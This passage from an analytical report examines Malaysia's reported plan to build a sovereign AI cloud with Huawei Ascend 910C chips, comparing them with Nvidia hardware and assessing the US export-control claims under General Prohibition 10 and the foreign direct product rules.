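Anwar said the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the telecommunications regulator, would develop the cloud, according to Bernama. He told parliament that "we can no longer rely on the old ways", especially since the United States had introduced the Cloud Act, as quoted in Sinar Daily's *RM5.9 billion allocated for R&D, development in the AI sector, says PM*. The 2018 law lets American courts order US technology companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad.

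The next day, Malaysia's digital ministry said in a press release, *Allocations In Belanjawan Madani 2026 Set To Spur Malaysia's Digital Transformation* (2025), that the cloud was meant to protect national data while allowing "large-scale AI applications". The press release did not mention a supplier, a type of chip or a completion date. *Owning the future* (2025), from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, defines a sovereign AI cloud more fully, as government-controlled infrastructure for training, storing and running AI models inside the country, under Malaysian law, rather than on foreign cloud platforms.

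The project is a small part of a 470 billion ringgit budget, and the money probably does not come from a ministry's own spending. MCMC is a federal statutory body, and a budget summary from Malaysia's Ministry of Finance lists investments by such bodies, and by companies the ministry owns, on a separate line. That line rose from 6.1 billion ringgit in 2025 to 10.8 billion in 2026. If the cloud belongs there, it accounts for nearly a fifth of the 2026 amount, and MCMC's tenders would contain more information about the purchase than the federal accounts.

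Telekom Malaysia (TM), the reported operator, welcomed the plan the day after the speech, according to The Vibes' *TM applauds Govt's commitment to digital infrastructure and economic reform* (2025). It had a commercial interest in doing so. *Cloud Alpha Edge*, a brochure for TM's own cloud service, warns public bodies that relying on large offshore platforms may bring "legal, operational and geopolitical exposures". According to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, TM already partners with Huawei and uses Huawei technology in its cloud, although its current AI computing service runs on Nvidia chips.

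The number of chips is unknown, but 2025 prices allow a rough estimate. Skyvast had budgeted about $20,000 per Ascend chip. At that price, the whole 2 billion ringgit would buy nearly 25,000 chips, but the money presumably also has to cover networking, software, staff and perhaps buildings. If half went on chips, Malaysia could afford about 12,000. Huawei's bid in Egypt is for 2,008 chips (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*), so Malaysia's order could be several times larger. It could also be much smaller, since the government might start with one or two machines.

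### What the Ascend 910C can do

Huawei made the 910C by putting two processor dies, each similar to the older 910B, side by side in one package. This let it roughly double the speed without a better manufacturing process. The table compares the 910C with two Nvidia chips, using the manufacturers' figures. Speed is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, and memory speed is how fast a chip can read its own memory, which often limits how quickly a model can produce an answer.

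| | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or first sold widely | 2025 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Speed (trillion operations a second) | about 780 | about 990 | about 2,250 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 141 | about 180 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 4.8 | about 8 |

The 910C is therefore not far behind the H200 on paper but has only about a third of the B200's speed. Nvidia began selling the faster B300 in 2025 and said in January 2026 that its next generation, Rubin, was in production.

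Huawei compensates with its 384-chip machine, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. The largest AI models do not fit in one chip's memory, so operators split each model across several chips, which then spend much of their time exchanging results. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle. The SuperPoD's chips are in 16 cabinets but share a fast optical network, and each can read the others' memory directly.

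The whole machine is faster than Nvidia's comparable product of the same period, the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips in one cabinet. Huawei's performs about 300,000 trillion operations a second and Nvidia's about 180,000. Huawei's also has more than three times the memory, but it needs over five times as many chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's. Huawei's machine uses roughly 2.3 times as much power per calculation.

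Malaysia could probably supply the power that Huawei's chips would need. Twelve thousand chips would fill about 31 of Huawei's machines and draw some 17 megawatts before cooling. Telekom Malaysia's joint venture with Singapore's Singtel is building a data centre in Johor whose first block will have 64 megawatts, according to Awani's *TM perluas kapasiti pusat data, perkukuh infrastruktur hijau*. Nobody has said that the sovereign cloud will go there, but the comparison suggests that power would add to the running costs rather than rule Huawei out.

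The 910C is also adequate for the most likely kind of work. A government that wants an AI system to search files, translate documents and answer officials' questions can run an existing open model instead of training its own. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, contains 671 billion numbers. Stored at one byte each, they would just fit in the memory of six 910Cs, though an operator would use more chips to serve many people at once. A 384-chip machine could run dozens of copies.

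Training a leading model would be harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, keeping Ascend for inference. DeepSeek had Huawei engineers on site to help. Telekom Malaysia would have less experience with the chips and probably less help from Huawei. TNW reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek was nonetheless planning a large order of Huawei chips for a new data centre.

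Software was a large part of the problem. Engineers have used Nvidia's CUDA tools to write AI programs for its chips since 2007, and new models and techniques usually work with CUDA first. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has far fewer users outside China. Most developers write in a higher-level framework such as PyTorch, which can run on both, so a common model may need little change. It is harder to run unusual models, or to find out why a program runs correctly but slowly. Telekom Malaysia's engineers would have to learn to handle these cases while running a second, Nvidia-based service.

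### Why not the newer Ascend 950?

One advantage of the Ascend 950 over the 910C for a government service is that it supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits saves memory and speeds up inference, usually with little loss of quality. Nvidia's recent chips also support such formats.

Bloomberg's sources did not say why Malaysia was looking at the older 910C. The likely reason is that the 950 is scarce, and the 910C is also more mature. Malaysia would probably gain no legal protection by waiting for the 950, since the May 2025 guidance seems to cover that chip too.

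### Is Huawei cheaper, and can it deliver?

Semafor wrote that Huawei was offering cheaper computing through "steep discounts" during a global memory shortage that could last until 2030. It gave no source for the discounts, and the Bloomberg story it was summarising doesn't mention the discounts or the shortage. No price for the Malaysian deal is public.

At 2025 prices, Huawei would have had to offer a large discount to be the cheaper choice, although Chinese chips are commonly assumed to be cheap. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Huawei was selling the 384-chip machine in China for about $8 million. Nvidia's 72-chip machine then cost roughly $3 million. Huawei's machine cost about 60% more for each unit of speed, so Huawei would have had to cut its price by more than a third to match Nvidia's, and Malaysia would still have had to pay for the extra electricity. Prices have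 surely changed since then, and a government buying a modest amount might not get Nvidia's best terms.

Huawei has a reason to offer such a discount. TNW noted that the company has no foreign government willing to be named as a customer, and argued that the precedent would be worth more to it than the 2 billion ringgit. That makes Semafor's claim plausible, but it remains unconfirmed.

The memory shortage is a weaker argument. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The 910C needs 128 gigabytes of it, so a shortage raises Huawei's costs as well as Nvidia's. American export controls have also restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. Malaysia would benefit only if Huawei had a stockpile or a domestic source and chose to use it for a foreign customer.

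Huawei may not be able to fill the order, for the same reason. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. An order for 12,000 would have been 6% of that, a noticeable share for a company already unable to meet demand in China. Bloomberg reported that Huawei's manufacturing outlook was improving, but demand has grown too. *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (Reuters, early December 2026) described three of China's largest technology companies moving money from Nvidia to Chinese chipmakers. Huawei would have to put Malaysia ahead of some of these buyers, which it might do for the publicity or because the Chinese government wanted it to.

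### Would Huawei chips make Malaysia more sovereign?

Anwar's main argument for the project is control over data. In April 2026 he told university students that he did not consider the Cloud Act reasonable, "but how does one argue with President Trump?"

The Cloud Act is a good reason not to put such data on a cloud run by Microsoft or Oracle, but a much weaker reason to avoid American chips. The law applies to companies that hold or control the data, and a chipmaker normally does neither. If Telekom Malaysia bought Nvidia chips and ran them in its own building, Nvidia would have no files to hand over. Telekom Malaysia evidently agrees, since its existing AI computing service uses Nvidia chips and, according to TM Global, it markets that service as "Sovereign GPU-as-a-Service".

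Some coverage blurs the distinction between why Malaysia would buy Chinese hardware and why it would keep the infrastructure in the country. TNW said the reason for buying Chinese was "data, not price". *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026) more carefully presents data protection as the reason for keeping the infrastructure in Malaysia. A Malaysian operator can meet that need with either American or Chinese hardware.

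Huawei's chips are also foreign, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Huawei has long denied that it would give customers' data to the Chinese government. How much the law matters here depends on what access Huawei would have after the sale. A supplier that sends software updates, monitors machines remotely or keeps engineers on site has more opportunities to obtain data than one that only delivers the hardware. Telekom Malaysia could reduce the risk by keeping the system off the internet and testing each update before installing it, and it should do the same with Nvidia's equipment. But Telekom Malaysia already uses Huawei technology in its cloud, so Huawei might end up supplying both the chips and the software that manages them, which would make independent checks harder.

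The case for Huawei is stronger if sovereignty means not depending on Washington's permission. American officials decide who may buy Nvidia's best chips and often change the rules, as they did when they dropped the planned cap on Malaysia's purchases. A Malaysian official could reasonably want at least one important system that the United States cannot withhold.

Huawei's chips would reduce the sovereign cloud's dependence on the United States without ending it. Washington could still make the system difficult to maintain, because its guidance also covers servicing. Malaysia would also come to depend on Huawei for spare parts and updates, and on the Chinese government's willingness to let the company export them. Buying from Huawei would diversify the country's suppliers, because most of its AI data centres use American technology, but the sovereign cloud would be replacing one foreign supplier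 with another. Using both American and Huawei chips in the system would spread the risk better, but Telekom Malaysia would have to maintain two sets of software.

Malaysian ministers see sovereignty as more than a question of where the hardware comes from. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, told parliament in June 2026 that it included Malaysia "making its own decisions on the use of AI", according to Bernama's *AI Nation* (2026). Fahmi Fadzil, the communications minister, said in April that the country must build its own capabilities and not merely use AI. He had just accompanied Anwar to the opening of a Huawei AI laboratory in Kuala Lumpur, Bernama's *Malaysia Strengthens AI Ecosystem, Boosts Cybersecurity* (2026) reported. Training and joint research might help Malaysia build those capabilities, but buying finished chips from any country would not.

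The government has signed cooperation agreements with both American and Chinese companies. On 9 July 2026, MCMC and the national cybersecurity agency signed a memorandum on sovereign AI and quantum computing with the American company IBM, according to IBM (2026). The cybersecurity agency also signed a memorandum with Huawei that month, covering shared intelligence, joint research and training, according to *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government*. MCMC, the regulator responsible for the sovereign cloud, signed the IBM memorandum two months before Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards a Chinese supplier.

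### A "purely commercial" decision?

Only one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the government sees the choice as purely commercial, and no minister is known to have said so publicly.

The claim is hard to take literally, because a government that builds a system to keep military secrets away from foreign courts is not making an ordinary business purchase. Based on the published figures, a buyer who cared only about speed, running costs and legal safety would probably choose Nvidia unless Huawei's price were very low. The claim makes more sense as a diplomatic message that Malaysia would be buying equipment, not taking China's side.

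Malaysia could still have commercial reasons to choose Huawei. Telekom Malaysia knows the company, and connecting Ascend machines to a cloud that already runs on Huawei technology should be easier than starting from nothing. Huawei may also have made the best offer in a tender that, some American officials complained, gave US companies too little chance to compete. The commercial explanation would look much stronger if Nvidia could bid directly in the second tender Malaysia was discussing and Huawei still won on price and terms that the government published. The government may also be leaning towards Huawei partly to have a rival offer to bargain with.

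### Where the decision stands

As of early December 2026, neither the Malaysian government, Telekom Malaysia nor Huawei appears to have announced a choice of chips for the sovereign cloud. There also seems to be no public information on whether the second tender went ahead. The reported preference for the 910C is three months old and may have changed.

Telekom Malaysia has had chances to mention the project. It welcomed the 2027 budget's support for AI and cloud services, but in general terms, according to Telecompaper's *TM welcomes Malaysia's Budget 2027 measures to expand connectivity, digital infrastructure*. On 18 November its chief executive, Amar Huzaimi Md Deris, discussed liquid cooling for powerful AI chips in an interview about the company's data centres. Awani's account of the interview does not mention Huawei or the sovereign cloud.

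Telekom Malaysia has been more open about other government work. When MCMC chose one of its subsidiaries to provide an undersea cable between peninsular Malaysia and the states of Sabah and Sarawak, the award became public, as Tanner reported in *TM Tech accepts offer to build Malaysia's SALAM subsea cable*. Bloomberg's sources say Telekom Malaysia has already won the operator's role in the AI project, but no similar notice seems to have appeared. The contract may not be final, or the government may be keeping it quiet because it involves military and intelligence data. An award notice from MCMC, a stock exchange filing by Telekom Malaysia or a minister's answer in parliament would be the first solid evidence of what Malaysia has decided to buy.

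## Why does the United States presume that these chips were made illegally?

General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in an item connected with an export violation, so the American claim against a Malaysian buyer needs a violation somewhere in the chip's history. BIS did not identify one in the May 2025 guidance. It reasoned that one had probably happened while Huawei and its suppliers were designing and making the chip. The argument has four premises:

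1. The Ascend 910C is fast enough to fall into 3A090, the US control category for advanced AI chips.
2. The chip is subject to the EAR, although it comes from China, because its makers used American software, technology or equipment.
3. Some steps in its production therefore needed a licence from BIS.
4. BIS probably gave no such licence, so somebody probably broke the rules.

The first premise is a matter of arithmetic. The others depend on what happened inside design offices and factories in China and Taiwan.

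### Premise 1: the 910C is fast enough

BIS sorts chips by "total processing performance". This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls into 3A090. The exact formula is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

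total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed listed on the data sheet. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

The 910C does about 781 trillion 16-bit operations a second, going by the total for Huawei's 384-chip machine in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*:

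781 × 16 ≈ 12,500

A technical paper on the same machine, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), allows a rough check. In one test, each chip processed 5,655 tokens (pieces of text) a second, which the paper equates to 3.76 tokens a second for each trillion operations a second of rated speed. Dividing 5,655 by 3.76 gives a rated speed of about 1,504 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying that by 8 gives a score of about 12,030. Both calculations put the 910C at about two and a half times the threshold.

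Huawei could not get the chip out of the category by showing that it is slower in practice, because BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims. An older, lower specification would not get it out either. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei's technical documents had reduced the number of processing cores in the top 910C from 50 to 24, the same number as in the fastest 910B. That 910B performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 6,400, still high enough for the category.

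A second test covers slower chips with high performance for their area. A chip that scores at least 1,600 falls into the top tier of 3A090 if it also scores at least 5.92 per square millimetre of silicon. The slowest 910B scores only 4,480, but CSET's illustrative die size of 422 square millimetres would give it a density of 10.6, so it would still qualify.

BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), an amendment issued in April 2026, changed only dates and left the thresholds in place. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register includes a higher figure, 21,000. BIS uses that figure to decide which applications qualify for case-by-case review when companies seek to sell American chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The higher figure does not remove the 910C from 3A090.

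### Premise 2: American law follows the chip

A chip can fall under 3A090 and still be outside BIS's jurisdiction. American law reaches Chinese chips through the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can apply to an item that is the immediate product of certain American technology or software, or that comes from a plant where a "major component" is such a product.

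BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One machine can therefore be enough if the factory cannot make the chip without it. The machine does not have to come from the United States, as long as its manufacturer built it with the specified American technology.

The item must also be going to a particular kind of place or customer. BIS relies on three versions of the rule for Chinese AI chips:

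- **The advanced computing rule** covers 3A090 chips bound for China and several dozen other countries, or for a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the delivery takes place. It also covers production files that a Chinese company develops for making a chip.
- **The footnote 1 rule** covers goods for companies whose Entity List entry carries that footnote. BIS designed it for Huawei in 2020.
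- **The footnote 4 rule** works in almost the same way for other listed Chinese organisations. BIS introduced it in 2022 for organisations it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the foreign direct product rule*.

The footnote 1 rule has no speed threshold. BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), lists the products the rule covers as "any item". BIS could therefore make much the same argument about Huawei chips that are too slow for 3A090, and even about the phone processors that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes for Huawei, which the guidance does not mention. For Huawei, 3A090 mainly identifies the chips BIS cares about. It matters more for Chinese designers that are not on the Entity List.

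The factual weakness of this premise is that BIS named no software or machine, and wrote only that such chips "likely" involved one or the other. The guess is reasonable because American companies dominate the software for designing advanced chips and make several kinds of factory equipment that are hard to replace. Eric Xu of Huawei said in 2023 that the company and its Chinese partners had developed design software for chips at 14 nanometres and above. The 910C uses a more advanced, 7-nanometre-class process, so his statement does not show that Huawei could have designed it without American tools.

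The presumption also has a legal weakness, because the EAR's coverage depends on where the item is going. Malaysia was not among the advanced computing rule's destinations in late 2024. The Biden administration's diffusion rule extended the list in January 2025, but according to Akin Gump, BIS then told its enforcement staff not to apply that rule. A Malaysian buyer's lawyer could argue that even if the EAR covered a 910C inside China, it no longer did once the chip left for a customer with no Chinese parent.

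BIS would have a good reply to this objection, because the footnote 1 rule also covers items that go into equipment Huawei produces, and the chips would presumably arrive in Malaysia inside Huawei's own servers. But the guidance does not address it, and the reply would be weaker if another company had built the servers.

### Premise 3: production needed licences

BIS listed three points at which somebody probably needed a licence:

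- when the designer sent the design files to the factory
- when the factory sent the finished chips to the designer or seller
- when a company with footnote 1 or footnote 4 took part in any transaction involving the chip's development or production

BIS applies these requirements to transfers within China as well as across borders. Suppose Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, in Shenzhen, sends a layout file to SMIC in Shanghai. BIS holds that HiSilicon needs permission from Washington if its engineers created the file with certain American software. SMIC likewise needs permission to send the chips back if it made them with American-derived equipment.

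This is the most ambitious part of the claim, since the transfer is between two Chinese companies and nothing crosses a border. BIS's text does cover such a transfer, but other governments may not accept that the United States can regulate it.

The timing of the rules may leave a gap in this presumption. BIS introduced the advanced computing rule in October 2022, the same month CSET first found the 910B in Huawei's documents. Huawei had probably sent the first design files for that chip to a factory before the rule existed. The 910C contains two similar dies, so part of its design may be equally old. The gap is narrow, because the footnote 1 rule dates from 2020 and BIS treats each later delivery of finished chips as a separate transfer.

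Another difficulty is that all three versions of the rule apply only if there is "knowledge" that the item is going to a covered place or company. Huawei and SMIC could hardly claim ignorance of each other, but a manufacturer that believed it was working for another customer might be able to claim it didn't know.

### Who made the silicon?

At least some of the 910C's silicon came from Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, produced the original Ascend 910 until 2020, when BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. According to CSET, Huawei then redesigned the chip for SMIC, and producing the resulting 910B took at least two years.

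Later evidence complicated that account. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made their processor dies. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by TechPowerUp, wrote that TSMC had made the "vast majority" of 910B and 910C chips, and that Huawei had got around the restrictions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

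Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, denied in 2024 that it had any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) noted that this would be enough for a million 910Cs, which use two dies each. Notebookcheck gave a larger figure, enough dies for nearly three million Ascend chips.

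Other sources say that SMIC makes the 910C. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists its dies as made with SMIC's second-generation 7-nanometre process. Notebookcheck reported that Huawei was producing the chip at SMIC while also using the smuggled TSMC dies.

The evidence for TSMC's role is stronger than the evidence for SMIC's because TechInsights examined the chips themselves. CSET inferred SMIC's role partly from specifications and press reports, and took the 910B's lower number of active cores as a sign of manufacturing trouble at SMIC. But examining a few chips cannot show what share of the total each company made. Huawei has most likely used both, with TSMC's dies in many of the earlier chips and SMIC's share growing as the stockpile of TSMC dies shrank.

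The stockpile may not have run out. Lockwood records that Huawei had installed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip machines by September 2026. A thousand full machines would hold 384,000 chips, well under the million that the reported stock could supply. But Huawei has also used dies in 910Bs and other servers, so these figures do not show where the dies in a 910C delivered to Malaysia would come from. The buyer might have to open a chip to find out, and a single shipment could contain both stockpiled dies and others.

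### What each origin means for the argument

The American case is much easier to make for chips that contain TSMC dies. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, which shows that it treated its factories as covered by the rule. The dies also crossed a border, from Taiwan to China. If they reached Huawei through an intermediary without a licence, somebody broke the EAR as BIS interprets it. CSIS stated outright that the shipments violated US export controls.

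Someone other than TSMC could have committed the violation. If Sophgo or a shell company deceived TSMC about the customer, TSMC might not have had the "knowledge" that the footnote 1 rule requires, but the intermediary and Huawei would have. General Prohibition 10 applies whoever committed the original violation. Even if TSMC believed the customer was Sophgo, it could still have a licensing problem. A single 910B die can score about 6,400, so a chip of that kind would have needed a licence for almost any customer in China once BIS had brought it into 3A090.

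BIS has since made it harder for a manufacturer to rely on a customer's word. Since January 2025, factories outside the United States that use equipment covered by the rule must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for them or the manufacturer can show that the chip has few enough transistors. This presumption is in the regulation but applies only to chip factories and packaging companies, while the presumption against buyers of Ascend chips appears only in guidance.

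The licence requirement for dies from SMIC is clear, but the facts are harder to establish, because a laboratory can often tell which company made a die but not which machines the company used. The best public clue is a Bloomberg report from March 2024, which cited unnamed sources as saying that SMIC had used equipment from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research to make a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei. SMIC probably used some of the same equipment for Ascend chips, because the manufacturing process is similar. If a complete list of SMIC's equipment showed that every essential machine was free of the specified American technology, it would defeat the claim that the chip falls under the EAR because of the factory's equipment. BIS could still argue that Huawei had used American design software.

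TechInsights also found parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, including an older type of high-bandwidth memory. BIS did not restrict sales of such memory to China in general until December 2024, so a Chinese company might have bought some of it legally before then. But since 2020, a supplier who knew the memory was for Huawei would probably have needed a licence. The guidance does not mention memory, and the American case does not depend on it.

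### Premise 4: BIS probably gave no licence

BIS wrote that the chips' design or production likely involved a violation "unless such authorization was obtained". BIS issues the licences and can check its own records, but its guidance did not say whether Huawei or any of its suppliers had ever applied for one. This may be because American law generally keeps licence applications confidential. BIS tells buyers to ask Huawei whether authorization was obtained.

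Even so, this premise is very likely true. BIS licensed some sales to Huawei after 2019, including chips for phones and laptops, and revoked several of those licences in 2024. But a licence to make an AI accelerator would have gone against the purpose of the 2022 controls. If one existed, Huawei would also have had a strong commercial reason to show it to customers after May 2025.

### How much has BIS proved?

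BIS proved very little in the guidance itself, which cites regulations but no investigation, court ruling or laboratory test. BIS wrote that the chips are "likely" subject to the EAR and that there is a "high probability" that somebody needed a licence. It was more tentative about companies with footnote 1 or 4, writing that they "may" have produced or ordered such chips. That caution makes sense for Chinese chips in general but is unnecessary for an Ascend, since Huawei designs and sells it.

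The strongest public evidence came from private researchers and concerns TSMC. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, but an investigation does not establish a violation. For SMIC-made chips, the public case still rests mostly on inference.

BIS had used a similar method before. In 2022, it began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of the EAR, which notified anyone who might service them that a violation had probably occurred. Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, sees the same logic in the chip guidance in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*.

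BIS had better evidence for the aircraft, because it identified particular planes whose flights others could check. With Ascend chips, it presumes a violation for every unit of a model, based on its beliefs about how factories work.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so BIS can use the presumption in its guidance to argue that a buyer knew of a violation, but the guidance cannot create the violation. On an ordinary reading of General Prohibition 10, somebody must actually have broken the rules, and BIS would presumably have to produce evidence of that in a contested case. Lichtenbaum was less reassuring for buyers, writing that a company that cannot show BIS authorised the chip's production "may be found liable".

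### How could a buyer rebut the presumption?

Crowell & Moring told clients that a buyer could overcome the presumption but would find it hard in practice. Disputing the 910C's speed would not work, and the few other options all depend on Huawei or BIS.

The most direct is to produce the licences for making the chip, but Huawei almost certainly has none.

The buyer could instead try to show that the chip was never subject to the EAR. That would require Huawei to disclose its design software and the factory to disclose its essential equipment. These are commercial secrets that American officials could use to find and close remaining supply routes. A letter of assurance would not be enough. BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell customers when an item may fall under the foreign direct product rule, but it does not regard even that as a complete check.

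A buyer could also ask BIS for permission. According to Crowell & Moring, the usual licence exceptions for advanced chips do not apply, so the buyer would need a separate waiver. BIS would probably not grant one for a project that it wants American suppliers to win. A Malaysian company that applied would also come close to accepting that the United States has authority over the purchase.

### Does the presumption extend to the Ascend 950?

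The guidance almost certainly covers every Chinese chip in 3A090, because the models that BIS named are only examples. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reads it the same way.

Huawei said in September 2025 that the 950 would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 8,000. Lockwood collected more detailed speeds from Huawei's technical white paper. The table shows three versions of the chip, with speeds in trillions of operations a second. The 950PR is mainly for inference, and the 950DT has faster memory.

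| Version | 16-bit speed | Score at 16 bits | 8-bit speed | Score at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, 28 cores | 425 | 6,800 | 804 | 6,432 |
| 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 7,776 | 919 | 7,352 |
| 950DT, fastest version | 547 | 8,752 | 1,034 | 8,272 |

BIS uses the highest score for each chip, but even the lowest score in the table is well above 4,800. The 950 scores lower than the 910C because it gets more of its speed from 8-bit and 4-bit calculations, which count for less per operation.

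The evidence of a violation would be different for the 950, however, because a laboratory that opened one would be less likely to find the kind of foreign parts that TechInsights found in the 910C. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei's suspected intermediaries in 2024, and the 950 is a new design, so Huawei cannot be making it from its stockpile of 910B dies. SMIC probably makes the chip, and the research group Epoch AI says Huawei also designed the memory.

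That would leave BIS relying on SMIC's equipment and Huawei's design software. But Huawei probably sent the final design to the factory after the 2022 rules took effect, so its argument about timing would be weaker. On BIS's reading, the 950 is legally no safer than the 910C, but BIS might find it harder to prove that anyone broke the rules in making it.

Crowell & Moring expected BIS to name more chips, but in November 2025 the document on BIS's website still listed only the original three. BIS appears not to have added the 950 since then, even though Huawei began selling a card based on it in March 2026.

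## What would US law forbid a Malaysian buyer to do, and is that claim accepted?

If somebody broke US export rules in making an Ascend 910C, as BIS presumes, General Prohibition 10 (GP10) forbids almost anything a Malaysian buyer could do with the chip. The prohibition applies if the buyer knows about the violation, even if it took no part in it and has no connection with the United States. The rules define knowledge broadly. China rejects the US claim, and Malaysia has avoided saying whether it accepts it.

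### The forbidden acts

GP10 has been in the EAR since at least 1996. Under the current text in BIS's *Part 736*, a person breaks it when four things are true:

1. The item is subject to the EAR.
2. Somebody has violated US export rules in connection with the item, is about to, or intends to.
3. The person knows this.
4. The person then does one of sixteen listed things with the item.

The rule bars sixteen acts. Nobody may order, buy, finance, store or use the item, or sell, lend, transfer, export, re-export, transport or forward it. The rule also bars removing, concealing or disposing of it, and ends with a catch-all, "or otherwise service".

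A company that learned of the violation only after installing the chips could not lawfully use, store, sell or scrap them without permission from BIS. Even leaving them switched off in the rack would count as storage. Lichtenbaum explains that GP10 used to come up mostly in similar cases, where a company found that it had exported something illegally, reported itself, and had to leave the goods alone until BIS's enforcement office granted a waiver.

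He also notes that a related section of the EAR forbids negotiating to bring about these acts. On a strict reading, a Malaysian tender team could break the rules by bargaining with Huawei over tainted chips, even before signing a contract.

### What counts as knowing

Under the EAR, knowledge of a violation includes awareness of a high probability that one has occurred, so a buyer can have that knowledge without being certain that a chip has an illegal history.

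BIS warns exporters that deliberately avoiding "bad" information would not shield them from liability and would usually count against them. It adds that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. Telekom Malaysia could not defend itself by saying that its purchasing staff had never heard of the May 2025 guidance if its lawyers had read it. It could hardly claim ignorance after September 2026, when news reports discussed its project and the warning together.

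BIS published the guidance partly to create this knowledge. It addressed the guidance to everyone and used the phrase "high probability", which also appears in the EAR's definition of knowledge. Lichtenbaum concludes that BIS has "effectively ensured" that the knowledge condition is met. Freshfields compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter for a whole industry. BIS normally sends these letters to single companies to tell them that particular sales need a licence. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had been told it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China.

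A buyer's lawyer could challenge the wording this method relies on, but that would probably not help much, because BIS issues the licences and is better placed than anyone to know whether one exists. BIS wrote of a high probability that somebody needed a licence, but said only that a violation was "likely" unless the licence existed. The lawyer could argue that "likely" falls short of the definition, and that reading BIS's opinion of Chinese factories is different from being aware of facts about them.

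### The precedent: aircraft in Russia

BIS first used GP10 in this way after Russia invaded Ukraine. From 24 February 2022, anyone taking an aircraft to Russia needed a licence if it was American-made, or foreign-made with more than 25% controlled American content. On 18 March, in *Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022), BIS listed aircraft that had flown there anyway. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the list would "put the world on notice". BIS warned that "any person anywhere", including inside Russia, could break GP10 by refuelling or repairing these aircraft or supplying parts for them.

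BIS plainly reused text from the 2022 announcement for the chips. Both documents notify "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad" and describe their lists as incomplete and open to updating. The 2022 announcement also contains a close parallel to "anywhere in the world", a phrase BIS later removed from its press release on Ascend chips.

BIS also applied GP10 to foreign companies' conduct in their own country. In a text that World Airline News reprinted, it accused the Russian airlines Aeroflot, Utair and Azur Air of breaking the rule by flying domestic routes with aircraft that had entered Russia without a licence. That is the nearest parallel to a Malaysian operator running Ascend chips in a Malaysian data centre.

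The parallel is imperfect because the airlines had themselves flown the aircraft into Russia, whereas Telekom Malaysia would have had no part in making the chips. BIS could also clear individual aircraft, but a buyer of Ascend chips has no comparable way to clear a particular chip. When owners in partner countries recovered some of the aircraft with permission, BIS took 12 off the list, while adding 73 others.

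Washington also tried harder to persuade other governments to cooperate over the aircraft. The U.S. government (2022) sent them a note asking for cooperation over the listed planes, and Bulgaria's civil aviation authority posted it online. Many of the governments it approached had imposed their own sanctions on Russia. No similar note about Ascend chips has become public, and no other government is known to have banned their use.

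### One order, six parties

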